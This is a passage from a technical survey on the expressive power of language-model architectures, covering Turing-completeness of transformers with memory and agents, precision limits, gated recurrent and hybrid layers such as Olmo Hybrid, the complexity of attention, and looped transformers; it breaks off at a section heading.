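Allowing the model to write up to two tokens per step removes the remaining limit. When the simulated head reaches the end of the string, the model writes a blank cell and a new end marker, making the string one token longer. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that this is enough to simulate any Turing machine, and that no such system is universal with one token per step.

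Schuurmans and colleagues then tested this queue-based arrangement on an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They translated a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols into 2,027 rules over 262 symbols and put all the rules into a prompt. With random sampling switched off, the model applied every rule correctly. Each step of any run uses one of these rules, so the check covers runs of every length, provided that the model always gives the same output for the same prompt. But the model only looks up rules in its prompt. The researchers also prove that a plain table of four-token sequences can simulate any Turing machine in the same arrangement, so the universality comes from the queue.

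### Reading and writing external memory

In an earlier demonstration, *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected a language model to an external dictionary that stores each tape cell under its number, along with the head's position and a prompt for the current state. In each cycle, the software fetches the prompt and inserts the symbol under the head. The model replies with the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move, and the software stores them. In state A with a 0 under the head, for example, the model's reply sets the state to B, writes 0 and adds 1 to the head's position.

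Schuurmans restricted the software to pattern matching and counting that a finite automaton can do, so that the software alone could not account for the system's universality. The same 15-state machine gives 29 cases, and Google's Flan-U-PaLM, with 540 billion weights, answered all of them correctly. However, some other models failed, the prompts took effort to design, and Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably handle "if, then, else" instructions, so the final prompts use only "if, then".

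The next table lists the power that Cui and colleagues assign to a fixed model under each kind of manager.

| Context manager | Storage | Power of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary | Constant | Regular languages at most |
| Queue, one new token per step | As long as the input | Same as a linear-space machine |
| Queue, up to two new tokens per step | Grows as needed | Same as a Turing machine |
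| Reads and writes external memory | Grows as needed | Same as a Turing machine |

### Fixed digits with an unlimited window

Qiao and colleagues prove that a transformer that stores numbers with fixed digits cannot do arithmetic of unlimited length, even if it can read a context of any length and write a chain of thought. A sum as simple as 1+1+1+…+1 shows why.

If the computer stores only $q$ decimal places, the angle that RoPE adds per token and the full circle are both whole multiples of $10^{-q}$, so the angles eventually repeat exactly. With two decimal places, a full circle is 6.28 radians. An angle that grows by 1.00 radian per token completes exactly 25 turns after 157 tokens, so two tokens 157 places apart receive the same positional signal.

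In the long sum, many tokens therefore have the same content and apparent position, and so receive the same attention score. Softmax adds up the exponentials of all the scores. If the exponential of the repeated score rounds to zero, further copies contribute nothing. Otherwise it is at least $10^{-q}$, and more than $10^{2q}$ copies push the total above $10^q$, the largest number the format can hold. Under the rounding rules in the proof, every weight of that attention head then becomes zero, and further copies make no difference.

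Qiao and colleagues extend this to all the layers. When the sum is long enough, removing a whole period of "+1" terms leaves the vector at the last position unchanged, so the model writes the same next token. The same holds after any continuation, so the two chains of thought are identical and end in the same answer. The correct answers differ, so the model must be wrong on at least one of the two sums.

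This takes an extremely long input. In the example with two decimal places, the proof requires about 1.6 million repetitions for every layer. With seven decimal places, the same formula gives more than $10^{21}$. Real models may fail much earlier, but for other reasons, and the theorem does not explain mistakes in sums of ordinary length.

### The theorems for unlimited precision

Qiao and colleagues' argument for transformers with unlimited precision relies on their dilution bound, which says that changing one token affects the output less and less as the input grows. Both of their theorems concern tasks with infinitely many *sensitive* inputs, where changing relatively few tokens changes the right answer. Arithmetic is one such task, since changing a single digit is enough to change the answer.

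One theorem applies only when the model's chosen token scores higher than every other token by at least a fixed margin. For long inputs, the dilution bound makes the scores for two neighbouring inputs nearly equal, so the model cannot choose a different token for each by that margin. The theorem does not cover decoding that always takes the highest-scoring token, however small its lead.

The other theorem does not assume a margin, but it does assume that the model's weights come from a randomised training procedure. Two neighbouring inputs with different answers must lead to different tokens at some point, even though the model gives tokens almost the same scores on both inputs. This is only possible if the constants that the last layer adds to the scores fall within a very narrow range, which shrinks towards zero as inputs lengthen. If the trained weights follow a continuous distribution,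 the probability that the constants stay within this range as inputs lengthen is zero.

The theorem also assumes that the number of acceptable chains of thought grows more slowly than roughly the square root of the input length. Qiao and colleagues consider this reasonable because a problem need not have many solution methods. But a model that words its reasoning freely has exponentially many possible chains, and the theorem does not cover it. Qiao and colleagues also point out that neither theorem carries over to the number formats used in practice. A format with finitely many values allows only finitely many settings of the weights, so if any setting works, training has a positive chance of finding it. They consider it an open question whether a transformer with unlimited precision is Turing-complete without such assumptions.

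### How an agent avoids the problem

An *agent* calls a language model repeatedly and uses other software to store and fetch information between calls. Qiao and colleagues define an agent with a decision transformer, an execution transformer, a memory, and a few simple tools. The memory holds the tape of a Turing machine, with the current state written just before the symbol under the head. In each cycle, the decision transformer determines whether to stop. If the machine continues, one tool cuts out the part of the tape around the head, the execution transformer rewrites it, and another tool puts the result back on the tape.

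The binary adding machine from the earlier worked example shows one cycle. The memory initially contains

0 1 [first addition] 1.

The tool passes "1 [first addition] 1" to the execution transformer. The machine's rule is to turn the 1 into a 0, move left and stay in the same state, so the transformer returns "[first addition] 1 0". The memory then contains

0 [first addition] 1 0.

Each call to a transformer involves only a few tokens, however long the tape becomes, so a constant number of digits is enough to avoid repeating angles and overflow. Qiao and colleagues prove that for every Turing machine there is such an agent, and that it needs at most one more cycle than the machine has steps. The number of layers and the number of digits do not depend on the length of the input, and a single transformer can play both roles if the tool adds a token indicating which one is required.

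A test of this idea used 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. A single model had to answer in one response. The agent chose one operation at a time, calculated it in a separate call, and left the software to copy the rest of the expression. With 30 operators, the agent's accuracy was higher by 23 percentage points with Llama 3.1 8B, 18 with Qwen3 8B and 35 with GLM-4.5-Air. Over all lengths, GLM-4.5-Air was right on 73% of the expressions alone and 83% as an agent. As an agent it made 126 mathematical errors instead of 341, but 90 of its responses were cut off or had the wrong format, up from 11. On short expressions the agent was sometimes no better, because every extra call is another chance to make a mistake.

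An expression with 30 operators is far shorter than the length at which using a fixed number of digits causes the failure in the proof. The experiment is evidence that dividing up the work makes small models more reliable, but it doesn't show whether they are universal.

### Low precision and summarised chains

Developers usually make models more capable by adding layers and width, while keeping 16 or even 8 bits per number. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, prove that a family of transformers that grows in this way can simulate Turing machines. These transformers use ordinary softmax attention, and their depth and width grow with the logarithm of the length of the longest run they must handle.

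Earlier constructions need more digits as the run gets longer, and they depend on ever smaller differences between attention scores. Brösamle and Eckstein write positions in binary, with one bit per entry of a vector, so that almost all numbers in the idealised network are −1, 0 or 1. The scores are whole numbers divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$, and the highest leads the others by at least $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$. Moderately larger weights are enough to concentrate softmax on the highest score. An extra feed-forward step then corrects any entry that is off by at most a quarter. The network finds the latest write to a tape cell by binary search over positions, using one layer per bit, which is one reason the depth grows. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit format suffices for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens, whereas rounding can break earlier constructions at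 short contexts even with 32 bits.

Their comparison with other proofs, below, gives orders of growth for a Turing machine that takes $t$ steps and uses $s$ tape cells.

| Construction | Layers | Width | Bits per number | Context | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | constant | constant | $\log t$ | $t$ | hard |
| Li and colleagues | constant | $\log t$ | constant | $t\log t$ | softmax |
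| Jiang and colleagues | constant | constant | $t$ | exponential in $t$ | softmax |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, full chain | $\log t$ | $\log t$ | $\log\log t$ | $t$ | softmax |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, summarised chain | $\log s$ | $\log s$ | $\log\log s$ | $s$ | softmax |

Brösamle and Eckstein describe the proof by Jiang and colleagues as the only one they know of that a single softmax transformer with fixed weights is Turing-complete, but Qiao and colleagues list it among the proofs that need a different model for each maximum length.

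In a *summarised chain of thought*, the model writes a segment of reasoning, ends it with a summary, and continues from the summary alone. In Brösamle and Eckstein's construction, the summary contains the Turing machine's whole configuration (its tape, state and head positions). Each segment is as long as the summary before it, up to a constant factor. Shorter segments would use most of the tokens for summaries, and longer ones would need a larger context. A computation that runs for a billion steps on 1,000 cells then needs thousands of tokens of context instead of billions, and the model's size depends on $\log_2 1000\approx10$ instead of $\log_2 10^9\approx30$.

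This construction is consistent with the result that summarising leaves only the power of a finite automaton. The model and its context must be large enough for the tape, so they grow with $s$. Each model in the family handles tapes up to some maximum size, and a machine with a bounded tape is a finite automaton.

Solving a standard-size Sudoku takes a bounded amount of memory, however long the search lasts. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a solver that tries possibilities and backtracks. Six layers were enough for a model that used summaries, but a model of the same size without summaries did badly when trained on puzzles with chains of up to 16,384 tokens. Increasing the depth to eight layers fixed this, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers hardly changed the results. A larger model with summaries, trained on puzzles whose full chains were at most 4,096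 tokens long, solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which took between one and nine million tokens each.

These results fit the theory, which predicted that more layers would help and more digits would not. But Brösamle and Eckstein caution that training often fails to find the solutions their proofs provide for simple automata.

### Finite computers and universal tools

A natural reply to the objection about scaling families is that every physical computer is finite. A laptop has a fixed amount of memory and therefore finitely many states, yet people reasonably call it a general-purpose computer because the same processor and program can continue with a larger disk. Similarly, the simulation by Schuurmans and colleagues starts with just enough memory for the input and adds a cell whenever the head reaches the end, so its memory is finite at every step.

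A proof about transformers should therefore be judged by whether a longer input needs only more storage or also a different machine. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the weights are the same at every input length, and only the context and the number of digits grow. This is fairly close to adding storage, although a chip's number format is harder to extend than a disk. Li and colleagues' construction needs a new model for each input length. Cui and colleagues place both constructions in the scaling family, which obscures this difference.

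Results about model families still provide useful resource bounds, and the Sudoku experiments tested a prediction of this kind. Cui and colleagues ask theorists to state which setting they assume and to include claims about explicit resource budgets and what models can learn.

Many deployed systems can also run Python programs. Cui and colleagues point out that such a system is Turing-complete whatever the transformer does, so an agent's universality is not evidence about the model inside it. To learn something about the model, theorists have to limit the other software, as Schuurmans did by restricting it to pattern matching. Qiao and colleagues set a looser limit, allowing tools to take time proportional to the length of the memory, which is enough to carry out one step of a universal Turing machine. Their theorem is informative mainly because the tools they actually use only search, replace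 and delete.

For a particular model in a particular system, the remaining question is whether it gets every step right. In the two demonstrations with universal machines, testing 29 and 2,027 cases could settle this, because the same short prompts recur throughout any run. Most agent work keeps producing new prompts, so no finite list of tests covers it, and errors accumulate. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and nothing corrects the mistakes, a run of 1,000 steps is entirely correct only about 37% of the time.

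## Recurrent layers combined with attention

A recurrent layer keeps a state inside the network and updates it once per token during a single forward pass, whereas an agent keeps its state in text outside the model and needs a new call for each update. Over a 10,000-token input, a recurrent layer makes 10,000 updates in order, even if the model is shallow. Fixed-depth attention cannot perform that many sequential steps, so it struggles with long series of permutations.

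The drawback of recurrent layers is that their memory has a fixed size. An attention layer stores a key and a value for every earlier token. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with 32 heads of 128 numbers each, at 16 bits per number, this takes 512 megabytes per layer after about 32,000 tokens. The recurrent layers in the paper's model take about 1 megabyte at any length. By the same counting argument as for summaries, a model that relies on this fixed memory alone cannot copy arbitrarily long strings.

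The amount of state a task requires also depends on the order of the input. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a recurrent network of fixed depth can answer their tree-shaped questions with a state of about $\log n$ numbers for $n$ nodes if the nodes arrive in a suitable order. In a bad order, the state needs about $n$ numbers. For example, if a formula lists all its values before its operators, the network has to hold every value because it can't compute anything until the operators arrive. For the same questions, a transformer needs either about $\log n$ layers, when the tree is balanced, or about $n$ tokens of chain of thought.

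### Linear recurrence

A classic recurrent network computes its new state as $h_t=\tanh(Wh_{t-1}+Ux_t)$, where $x_t$ is the vector for token $t$, and $W$ and $U$ are learned matrices. Because of the tanh function, the network has to finish step 499 before it can start step 500, which makes training on long texts slow. A *linear recurrent layer* leaves out the function between steps:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}A_t + B_t .$$

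The matrices $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the current token but not on the state, so the layer can compute all of them at once. Two updates in a row then combine into one update of the same form:

$$S_{t+1} = S_{t-1}\,(A_tA_{t+1}) + (B_tA_{t+1}+B_{t+1}).$$

A computer can therefore combine the updates in pairs instead of running them one after another, as a network of logarithmic depth does with permutations. The number of operations grows linearly with the length of the text rather than quadratically.

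In the simplest version, *linear attention*, each token produces a query, a key and a value, as in ordinary attention. *SinkState* (2026) writes the update as $S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}+v_tk_t^\top$, with the output $y_t=S_tq_t$. The decay $\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1. Without decay, multiplying out the sum gives

$$y_t=\sum_{j\le t}(k_j\cdot q_t)\,v_j .$$

A recurrent layer that stores its keys and values in a single matrix performs attention without the softmax, which is why it copies poorly. A lookup returns one stored value unmixed with others only if its key is at right angles to all the other keys, and a space of 96 dimensions has room for at most 96 such keys. The 97th key must overlap with earlier ones, so the lookup returns a blend of values. Softmax would sharpen the blend by favouring the best match, but that requires a separate score for each key, which the single matrix no longer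 contains.

### Flipping a stored sign

The *delta rule* lets a layer overwrite old information. It multiplies the state by $I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top$ before each write, where $I$ is the identity matrix, $k_t$ has length 1 and $\beta_t$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\beta_t=1$, this erases whatever the state held under the key $k_t$, much as an assignment replaces the old value of a variable. *Gated DeltaNet* (GDN) combines the delta rule with a decay. Merrill and colleagues use a variant with an extra factor of 2:

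$$S_t=S_{t-1}\,\alpha_t\,(I-2\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)+v_tk_t^\top,\qquad y_t=S_tq_t .$$

When $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are close to 1, the update multiplies the old state by approximately $I-2kk^\top$. This matrix maps $k$ to $k-2k=-k$, so it reverses the sign of the state's component along $k$ and leaves components orthogonal to $k$ unchanged.

That is enough to compute parity. A start token writes the number $+1$ along $k$, and no later token writes anything. At each 1 in the input, the layer sets $\beta_t$ close to 1 and the stored number changes sign. At each 0, it sets $\beta_t$ close to 0 and the number stays the same. On 110100, the string that the earlier constructions handled by counting, the stored number goes from $+1$ to $-1, +1, +1, -1, -1, -1$. The final $-1$ means that the number of 1s is odd. The same weights work at every length, whereas a transformer without a chain of thought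 needed more units, more layers or larger weights as the string grew. In exact arithmetic, $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ never reach 1, so the stored number slowly shrinks, but a computer rounds a value close enough to 1 to exactly 1.

The same factor can swap two stored items. For $k=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$,

$$I-2kk^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad I-kk^\top=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

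The first matrix swaps a stored pair, turning (3, 7) into (7, 3). The second turns it into (5, 5), which loses the order, and this is the closest the original GDN can get to a swap. With five columns instead of two, one swap per token can track an arrangement of five objects.

An *eigenvalue* is the number by which a matrix multiplies a vector that it keeps on the same line. Along $k$, the original GDN has the eigenvalue $1-\beta_t$, which can reach 0 but cannot be negative, so the layer can erase a stored sign but cannot reverse it. According to Merrill and colleagues, Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear use GDN layers without the extension. Two older designs, S4 and Mamba, multiply each entry of the state by its own number, and an earlier proof shows that they, like transformers, can compute only functions in TC0.

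Negative eigenvalues are not the only route to parity. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives a layer that applies two matrices per symbol, each with no eigenvalue except 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cube of the product is $-I$, so the state repeats after six symbols, and its position in that cycle shows whether the count so far is even. But these factors are not symmetric, whereas $I-\beta kk^\top$ always is, so the construction does not carry over directly to a standard GDN layer.

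### A task that needs both kinds of layer

A *hybrid model* mixes attention layers with recurrent layers. Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids can solve a problem they call *state-based recall*, which neither kind of layer can solve alone. The problem is a simplified form of executing code. A program defines a list of bits and five variables that point into the list, then swaps variables many times. The model must output the bit that the first variable points to at the end.

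In one example, positions 0 to 3 hold the bits 0, 1, 1, 0, and variables a, b, c, d, e start with the values 3, 0, 2, 1, 0. The program swaps a with c, then a with d. Variable a goes from 3 to 2 to 1, so it ends up pointing to the bit at position 1, which is 1. A hybrid can use GDN layers to track the swaps and then attention to look up position 1. It can also use attention first to look up the five variables' bits, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and then GDN layers to swap those bits.

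A fixed-depth transformer with log precision cannot do this at every length unless TC0 equals NC1, because tracking the swaps includes the five-object permutation task as a special case. The obstacle for a recurrent network does not depend on that assumption. Its state would have to hold all the bits, because they come first in the input, before anything indicates which one will be needed.

A second theorem shows that a fixed-depth hybrid with polynomially many filler tokens can solve every problem in NC1, including the evaluation of Boolean formulas. Transformers with filler tokens can solve only problems in TC0. The proof uses Barrington's result. Attention layers rewrite the problem as a list of swaps, and GDN layers carry them out.

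Merrill and colleagues then trained small models on short programs of these types, adding intermediate checks that revealed the current state. With up to 128 swaps, the GDN network and the hybrid tracked the variables almost perfectly, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly. Without negative eigenvalues, the GDN network scored 22% at 128 swaps, about what guessing among five values would give. When the task was to read one bit out of a list of 128, the GDN network scored 68%, where guessing gives 50%, and the hybrid made no errors. On state-based recall, only the hybrid with negative eigenvalues stayed close to perfect at every length tested. The hybrid without them fell to 57% at 128 swaps.

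### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

To test whether any of this helps an ordinary language model, Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid, with 7.0 billion weights, on up to 6 trillion tokens. They compared it with Olmo 3 7B, a transformer with 6.8 billion weights from the same developer, the Allen Institute for AI. In three out of every four layers of Olmo 3, attention reaches back only 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces these with GDN layers and keeps full attention in every fourth layer.

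Olmo Hybrid needed 35% fewer training tokens to reach the same prediction error on web text, and 49% fewer to reach the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. At the end of the main training run it was ahead in mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) and on multiple-choice questions, but behind in code (17.1 against 19.6) and in answering open questions (66.8 against 68.5). On LBPP, a programming test that the developers had held back, it scored 2.9 against 6.3. The hybrid was therefore worse at writing programs at that stage, but the theorem concerns tracing programs, which is a different task.

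After a later stage of training on selected data, Olmo Hybrid was ahead in all five areas of the developers' test suite, with a lead of 0.8 points in code. This comparison is less controlled, because Merrill and colleagues also filtered the data mixture, doubled the batch size and merged two separate runs at this stage.

The largest gain came on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts. The columns give text length in tokens. YaRN and DroPE extend a model to longer texts, YaRN by adjusting the rotary position encoding and DroPE by removing it.

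| Model and method | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

At 64,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid with DroPE scores 85.0 and Olmo 3 with YaRN scores 70.9. The gap shrinks from 14.1 points to 6.0 when both models use YaRN, and the comparison includes no Olmo 3 model with DroPE. Merrill and colleagues suspect that DroPE suits hybrids especially well because recurrent layers read tokens in order and so carry positional information anyway. Part of the 6.0-point gap may reflect Olmo 3's 4,096-token attention windows, since the hybrid replaced exactly the layers that cannot attend further back. Olmo 3 scored higher on the shortest texts.

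The hybrid also did worse at long reasoning. After both models had trained on long chains of thought, Olmo Hybrid scored higher than the transformer on MMLU (80.5 against 74.9) but lower on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition (66.2 against 69.6). After two more stages, which trained the models to answer without a chain of thought, the hybrid scored 10.1 on AIME and the transformer scored 23.5. Merrill and colleagues reused training data designed for the transformer, and expect that adapting it to the hybrid would help.

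A recurrent state also accumulates rounding errors, because each update starts from the result of the last one. Olmo Hybrid's scores fell sharply under some standard software settings. Storing the state with 32 bits per number instead of 16 roughly restored them. Switching off an optimisation did too, but it cut the model's speed to between half and nine-tenths of the transformer's.

### Does expressive power explain the gain?

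State-based recall is hardly a common problem in web text, so it is not obvious why solving it should lower the prediction error there. Merrill and colleagues first measured the effect more carefully. They trained transformers, pure GDN networks and hybrids with 60 million to 1 billion weights on the same data and fitted the formula

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{0.22}}+\frac{B}{D^{0.22}},$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The only clear difference was in $B$, which was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. Because the exponent is so small, a $B$ that is 12% lower is worth a great deal of data. Taken by itself, it would let a model reach the same error with about 1.8 times fewer tokens. The full fit projects a saving of 1.3 times at 1 billion weights and 1.9 times at 70 billion, the second of which lies far outside the range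 of the experiments.

The paper explains a lower $B$ by extending an existing model in which predicting text consists of many separate skills, some common and most rare, and a network acquires a skill once it has seen enough examples. The extension assumes that an architecture can express some skills compactly and others only by something like a large table of cases, which takes more examples. Raising the share of skills the architecture can express compactly then lowers the error at every amount of data without changing the exponents, which fits the measurements.

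Their formula also gives a rough estimate of the share of skills the transformer would have to be unable to express to account for the difference in $B$, assuming the hybrid can express them all. If the transformer needs 1,000 times as many examples for each skill it cannot express, the share is about 4%. If it needs only 10 times as many, the share is about 20%. Nobody has counted such skills in real text, but both figures look high for tasks as specialized as composing long permutations.

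A more direct test would be to remove the extra expressive power and see whether the gain disappears. The next table gives the average error, in bits per byte of text, of models with about 1 billion weights on an easy test suite. Lower is better.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.682 |
| GDN only | 0.677 |
| Hybrid, GDN with negative eigenvalues | 0.669 |
| Hybrid, GDN without negative eigenvalues | 0.667 |
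| Hybrid, Mamba-2 | 0.698 |

Removing the negative eigenvalues ruined state tracking in the small synthetic tests but made almost no difference here, so the ability to flip signs and swap items is unlikely to be the source of the gain. The poor result for Mamba-2, which cannot go beyond TC0, fits the theory better, but Mamba-2 differs from GDN in many other ways. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge the conflict, noting that GDN without negative eigenvalues might still solve some problems that transformers cannot, and that GDN may simply make training more stable. The table also slightly overstates GDN's advantage, because a GDN model has more weights than a transformer with the same layout. The fitted formula corrects for this.

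Inductive bias would explain the results at least as well as expressive power. Even the original GDN is built to favor recent information, through its decay, and the latest value stored under a key, through the delta rule. In text, newer information often replaces older information, as when a character moves to another city or a variable takes a new value. A layer that starts with the right preference needs fewer examples to learn a function, whether or not another architecture could represent it. The published experiments do not separate the two explanations.

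### How hybrids divide the work

Several developers now use hybrids, with different layouts. Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear have three recurrent layers per attention layer, like Olmo Hybrid. Nemotron-H uses attention in only 8% of its layers, and Falcon-H1 runs attention and a recurrent layer side by side in every layer. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October 2026, combines recurrent layers with a sparse form of attention.

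Models without attention do badly at finding information. Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent model with 7 billion weights, trained on 6 trillion tokens, scored 68.2 on RULER at 4,000 tokens, 4.7 at 32,000 and zero at 64,000. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tests the two kinds of memory within a single model. After the model reads a text, the researchers keep either the stored keys and values or the recurrent state, reset the other, and give the model a question. They conclude that the model cannot use the recurrent state as a memory to look things up.

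*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) studies hybrids in which retrieval already succeeds and attributes building the query to the recurrent layers. This matches one of the two solutions to state-based recall, in which recurrence determines which position matters and attention retrieves the content at that position.

However, real hybrids may not learn such combinations. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), no hybrid learned to combine two facts reliably without writing down the intermediate result, across several layouts and shares of attention. Merrill and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and their small models learned the task from programs that revealed intermediate states.

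### Does exact attention need quadratic time?

A hybrid with full attention in every fourth layer does less work than a model with full attention throughout, but the work still grows with the square of the text length $n$. For a million tokens, each full-attention layer compares about half a trillion pairs. Linear attention avoids this because its score is a plain dot product. In *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022), Keles and colleagues prove that attention takes linear time whenever the score is a polynomial. They also prove that the usual exponential score needs roughly quadratic time, assuming the *strong exponential time hypothesis* (SETH). In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved a similar bound, also under SETH, for close approximations when the query and key entries are larger than about $\sqrt{\log n}$.

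Under SETH, no algorithm can decide whether a logic formula has a solution much faster than by trying all settings of its $N$ variables. SETH is linked to attention through the *orthogonal vectors* problem, the problem of deciding whether two lists of $n$ vectors of 0s and 1s contain a pair, one from each list, with dot product 0. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (Zhou, 2026) gives the standard first step. This step splits the variables into two halves, lists all $2^{N/2}$ settings of each half, and gives each half-setting a vector with one entry per condition in the formula. An entry is 1 if the half-setting alone fails to meet the condition, and 0 otherwise. Two half-settings, one from each list, together solve the formula exactly when their vectors are orthogonal. Since $n = 2^{N/2}$, an algorithm that finds orthogonal pairs in $n^{1.9}$ steps would solve the formula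 in about $2^{0.95N}$ steps, which would contradict SETH.

The second step uses attention to find orthogonal pairs. Swapping the 0s and 1s in each vector $b$ of the second list gives $b'$. The dot product $a\cdot b'$ is the number of 1s in $a$ minus $a\cdot b$, so its largest value over the list equals the number of 1s in $a$ exactly when some $b$ is orthogonal to $a$. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) shows how one attention calculation finds this largest value. The vectors $b'$ are both keys and values, and $\lambda a$ is the query. The dot product of the output with $a$ is then a softmax average of the scores $a\cdot b'$, and for $n$ vectors it falls short of the largest score by at most $(\ln n)/\lambda$. For a million vectors, $\lambda=28$ brings this below one half. The scores are whole numbers, so rounding gives the largest one exactly.

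In October 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted SETH. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a fast algorithm for formula satisfiability, but the reverse does not follow. Chukhin (2026) notes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the conjecture that orthogonal vectors need nearly quadratic time is still open. Attention's quadratic lower bound still holds, but it now depends directly on that conjecture.

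The remaining support for the conjecture is moderate. Researchers have looked for faster algorithms for years and found only slight improvements. Chukhin proves without any assumption that AC0 circuits need at least $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ gates, for every $\varepsilon>0$, once the vectors are long enough (some power of $\log n$). Such circuits cannot even compute parity, so this is weak evidence about ordinary computers. Zhou derives the hardness of orthogonal vectors from a different hypothesis about formulas, which other researchers proposed only in 2026. In the same month that SETH was refuted, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted the similar long-standing conjecture that finding three numbers with sum zero in a list takes nearly quadratic time. Their algorithm takes about $n^{1.9992}$ steps.

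None of this has made attention faster in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. Huang and Chen have a faster method for attention itself, which takes about $n^{2-2/(\lfloor d/2\rfloor+1)}$ steps when the vectors have a fixed length $d$. This is nearly linear for $d=3$. The original transformer has $d=64$ per head, so the exponent is 1.94, which saves a factor of about 2.3 at a million tokens, ignoring logarithmic factors.

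Developers therefore accept approximations. DeepSeek's sparse attention, which many open-weight models have adopted in some form since September 2025, uses a scoring step that takes little compute to select, for example, 2,048 earlier tokens, and applies full attention only to those. The scoring step still examines every earlier token, so total compute stays quadratic, but with a much smaller constant. Ding (2026), in *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs*, proves that shallow networks with this kind of attention do hardly better than guessing on a task that two layers of full attention solve. The task is to compute an address from parities of many input bits and then look up the bit stored there.

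The theorem gives little support for Ding's suggestion that this limit may help explain why open-weight models have recently fallen further behind closed ones. In Ding's own construction, three sparse layers that each select 2,048 tokens are enough for a table of about 4 million entries, and deployed models have dozens of layers. The developers also differed in many other ways as the gap widened, including in computing power and training data.

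## Repeated layers and reasoning in hidden states

A *looped transformer* runs the same layers several times before it predicts the next token, which gives it more sequential steps. A recurrent layer gains steps by moving along the text, with one update per token. Running four layers 30 times gives 120 rounds of attention with the weights of only four layers, and the model writes no tokens between rounds. Chain of thought also adds rounds, but each intermediate result has to pass through a token that carries about 17 bits, while a loop passes on the full vector at every position.

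The number of repeats is set separately from the weights, so it can grow with the input length, as it does in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for regular languages.

### One rule, applied repeatedly

An ordinary transformer with 32 layers has 32 sets of weights and can do something different in each layer. A looped transformer reuses one set, so it favours functions that come from applying a single rule repeatedly. For example, combining a thousand permutations in pairs takes ten rounds, and an ordinary transformer has to learn the pairing rule separately in ten layers. If it trains only on lists of up to 16 permutations, it never needs more than four rounds, so its later layers are not trained to carry out a fifth. A looped transformer has to learn the rule only once and can then apply it for more rounds.

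Reusing layers helps only if the rule is the same in every round. In the pairing scheme, the distance between partners doubles each round, so the shared layers must compute it from something in the vectors, such as a counter. With a counter, a large enough block of layers can behave like a different layer on each repeat. Sharing weights therefore doesn't limit which functions a model can compute in principle, but functions with many distinct steps need a larger shared block, and sharing leaves fewer weights for storing facts. In a 2025 comparison by Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues, a model that ran 12 layers twice predicted ordinary text less well than one with 24 separate layers, but scored higher on arithmetic word problems.

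### From the Universal Transformer to looped language models

Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced the Universal Transformer, the best-known early transformer with repeated layers, in 2018. It applies one block of attention and feed-forward layers repeatedly and adds a signal that indicates the current repeat. In one variant, each position accumulates a halting score and stops changing once the score passes a threshold, so harder parts of the input can receive more computation.

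Dehghani and colleagues trained the Universal Transformer on strings of 40 digits and tested it on strings of 400. It copied 91% of the digits correctly, against 53% for an ordinary transformer, but got the whole string right only 35% of the time. On addition it got 34% of the digits right, against 7%. Repeating the same layer helped a good deal but did not make the network reliable.

Jonas Geiping and colleagues scaled the idea up in 2025 with a language model of 3.5 billion weights, trained on 800 billion tokens. It has two layers at the start, four in the loop and two at the end, so running the loop 32 times gives 132 layers in total. They chose the number of repeats at random during training, which kept the model usable with many different numbers of repeats. More repeats at test time improved its results, especially in mathematics.

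A follow-up study by Wenquan Lu and colleagues was less encouraging. The model got only about 5% of grade-school maths problems right when it answered without written steps, even with many repeats, and about 25% when it wrote the steps out. The loop could in principle have carried out those steps internally, but training had apparently not taught it to.

### Feeding a hidden state back as input

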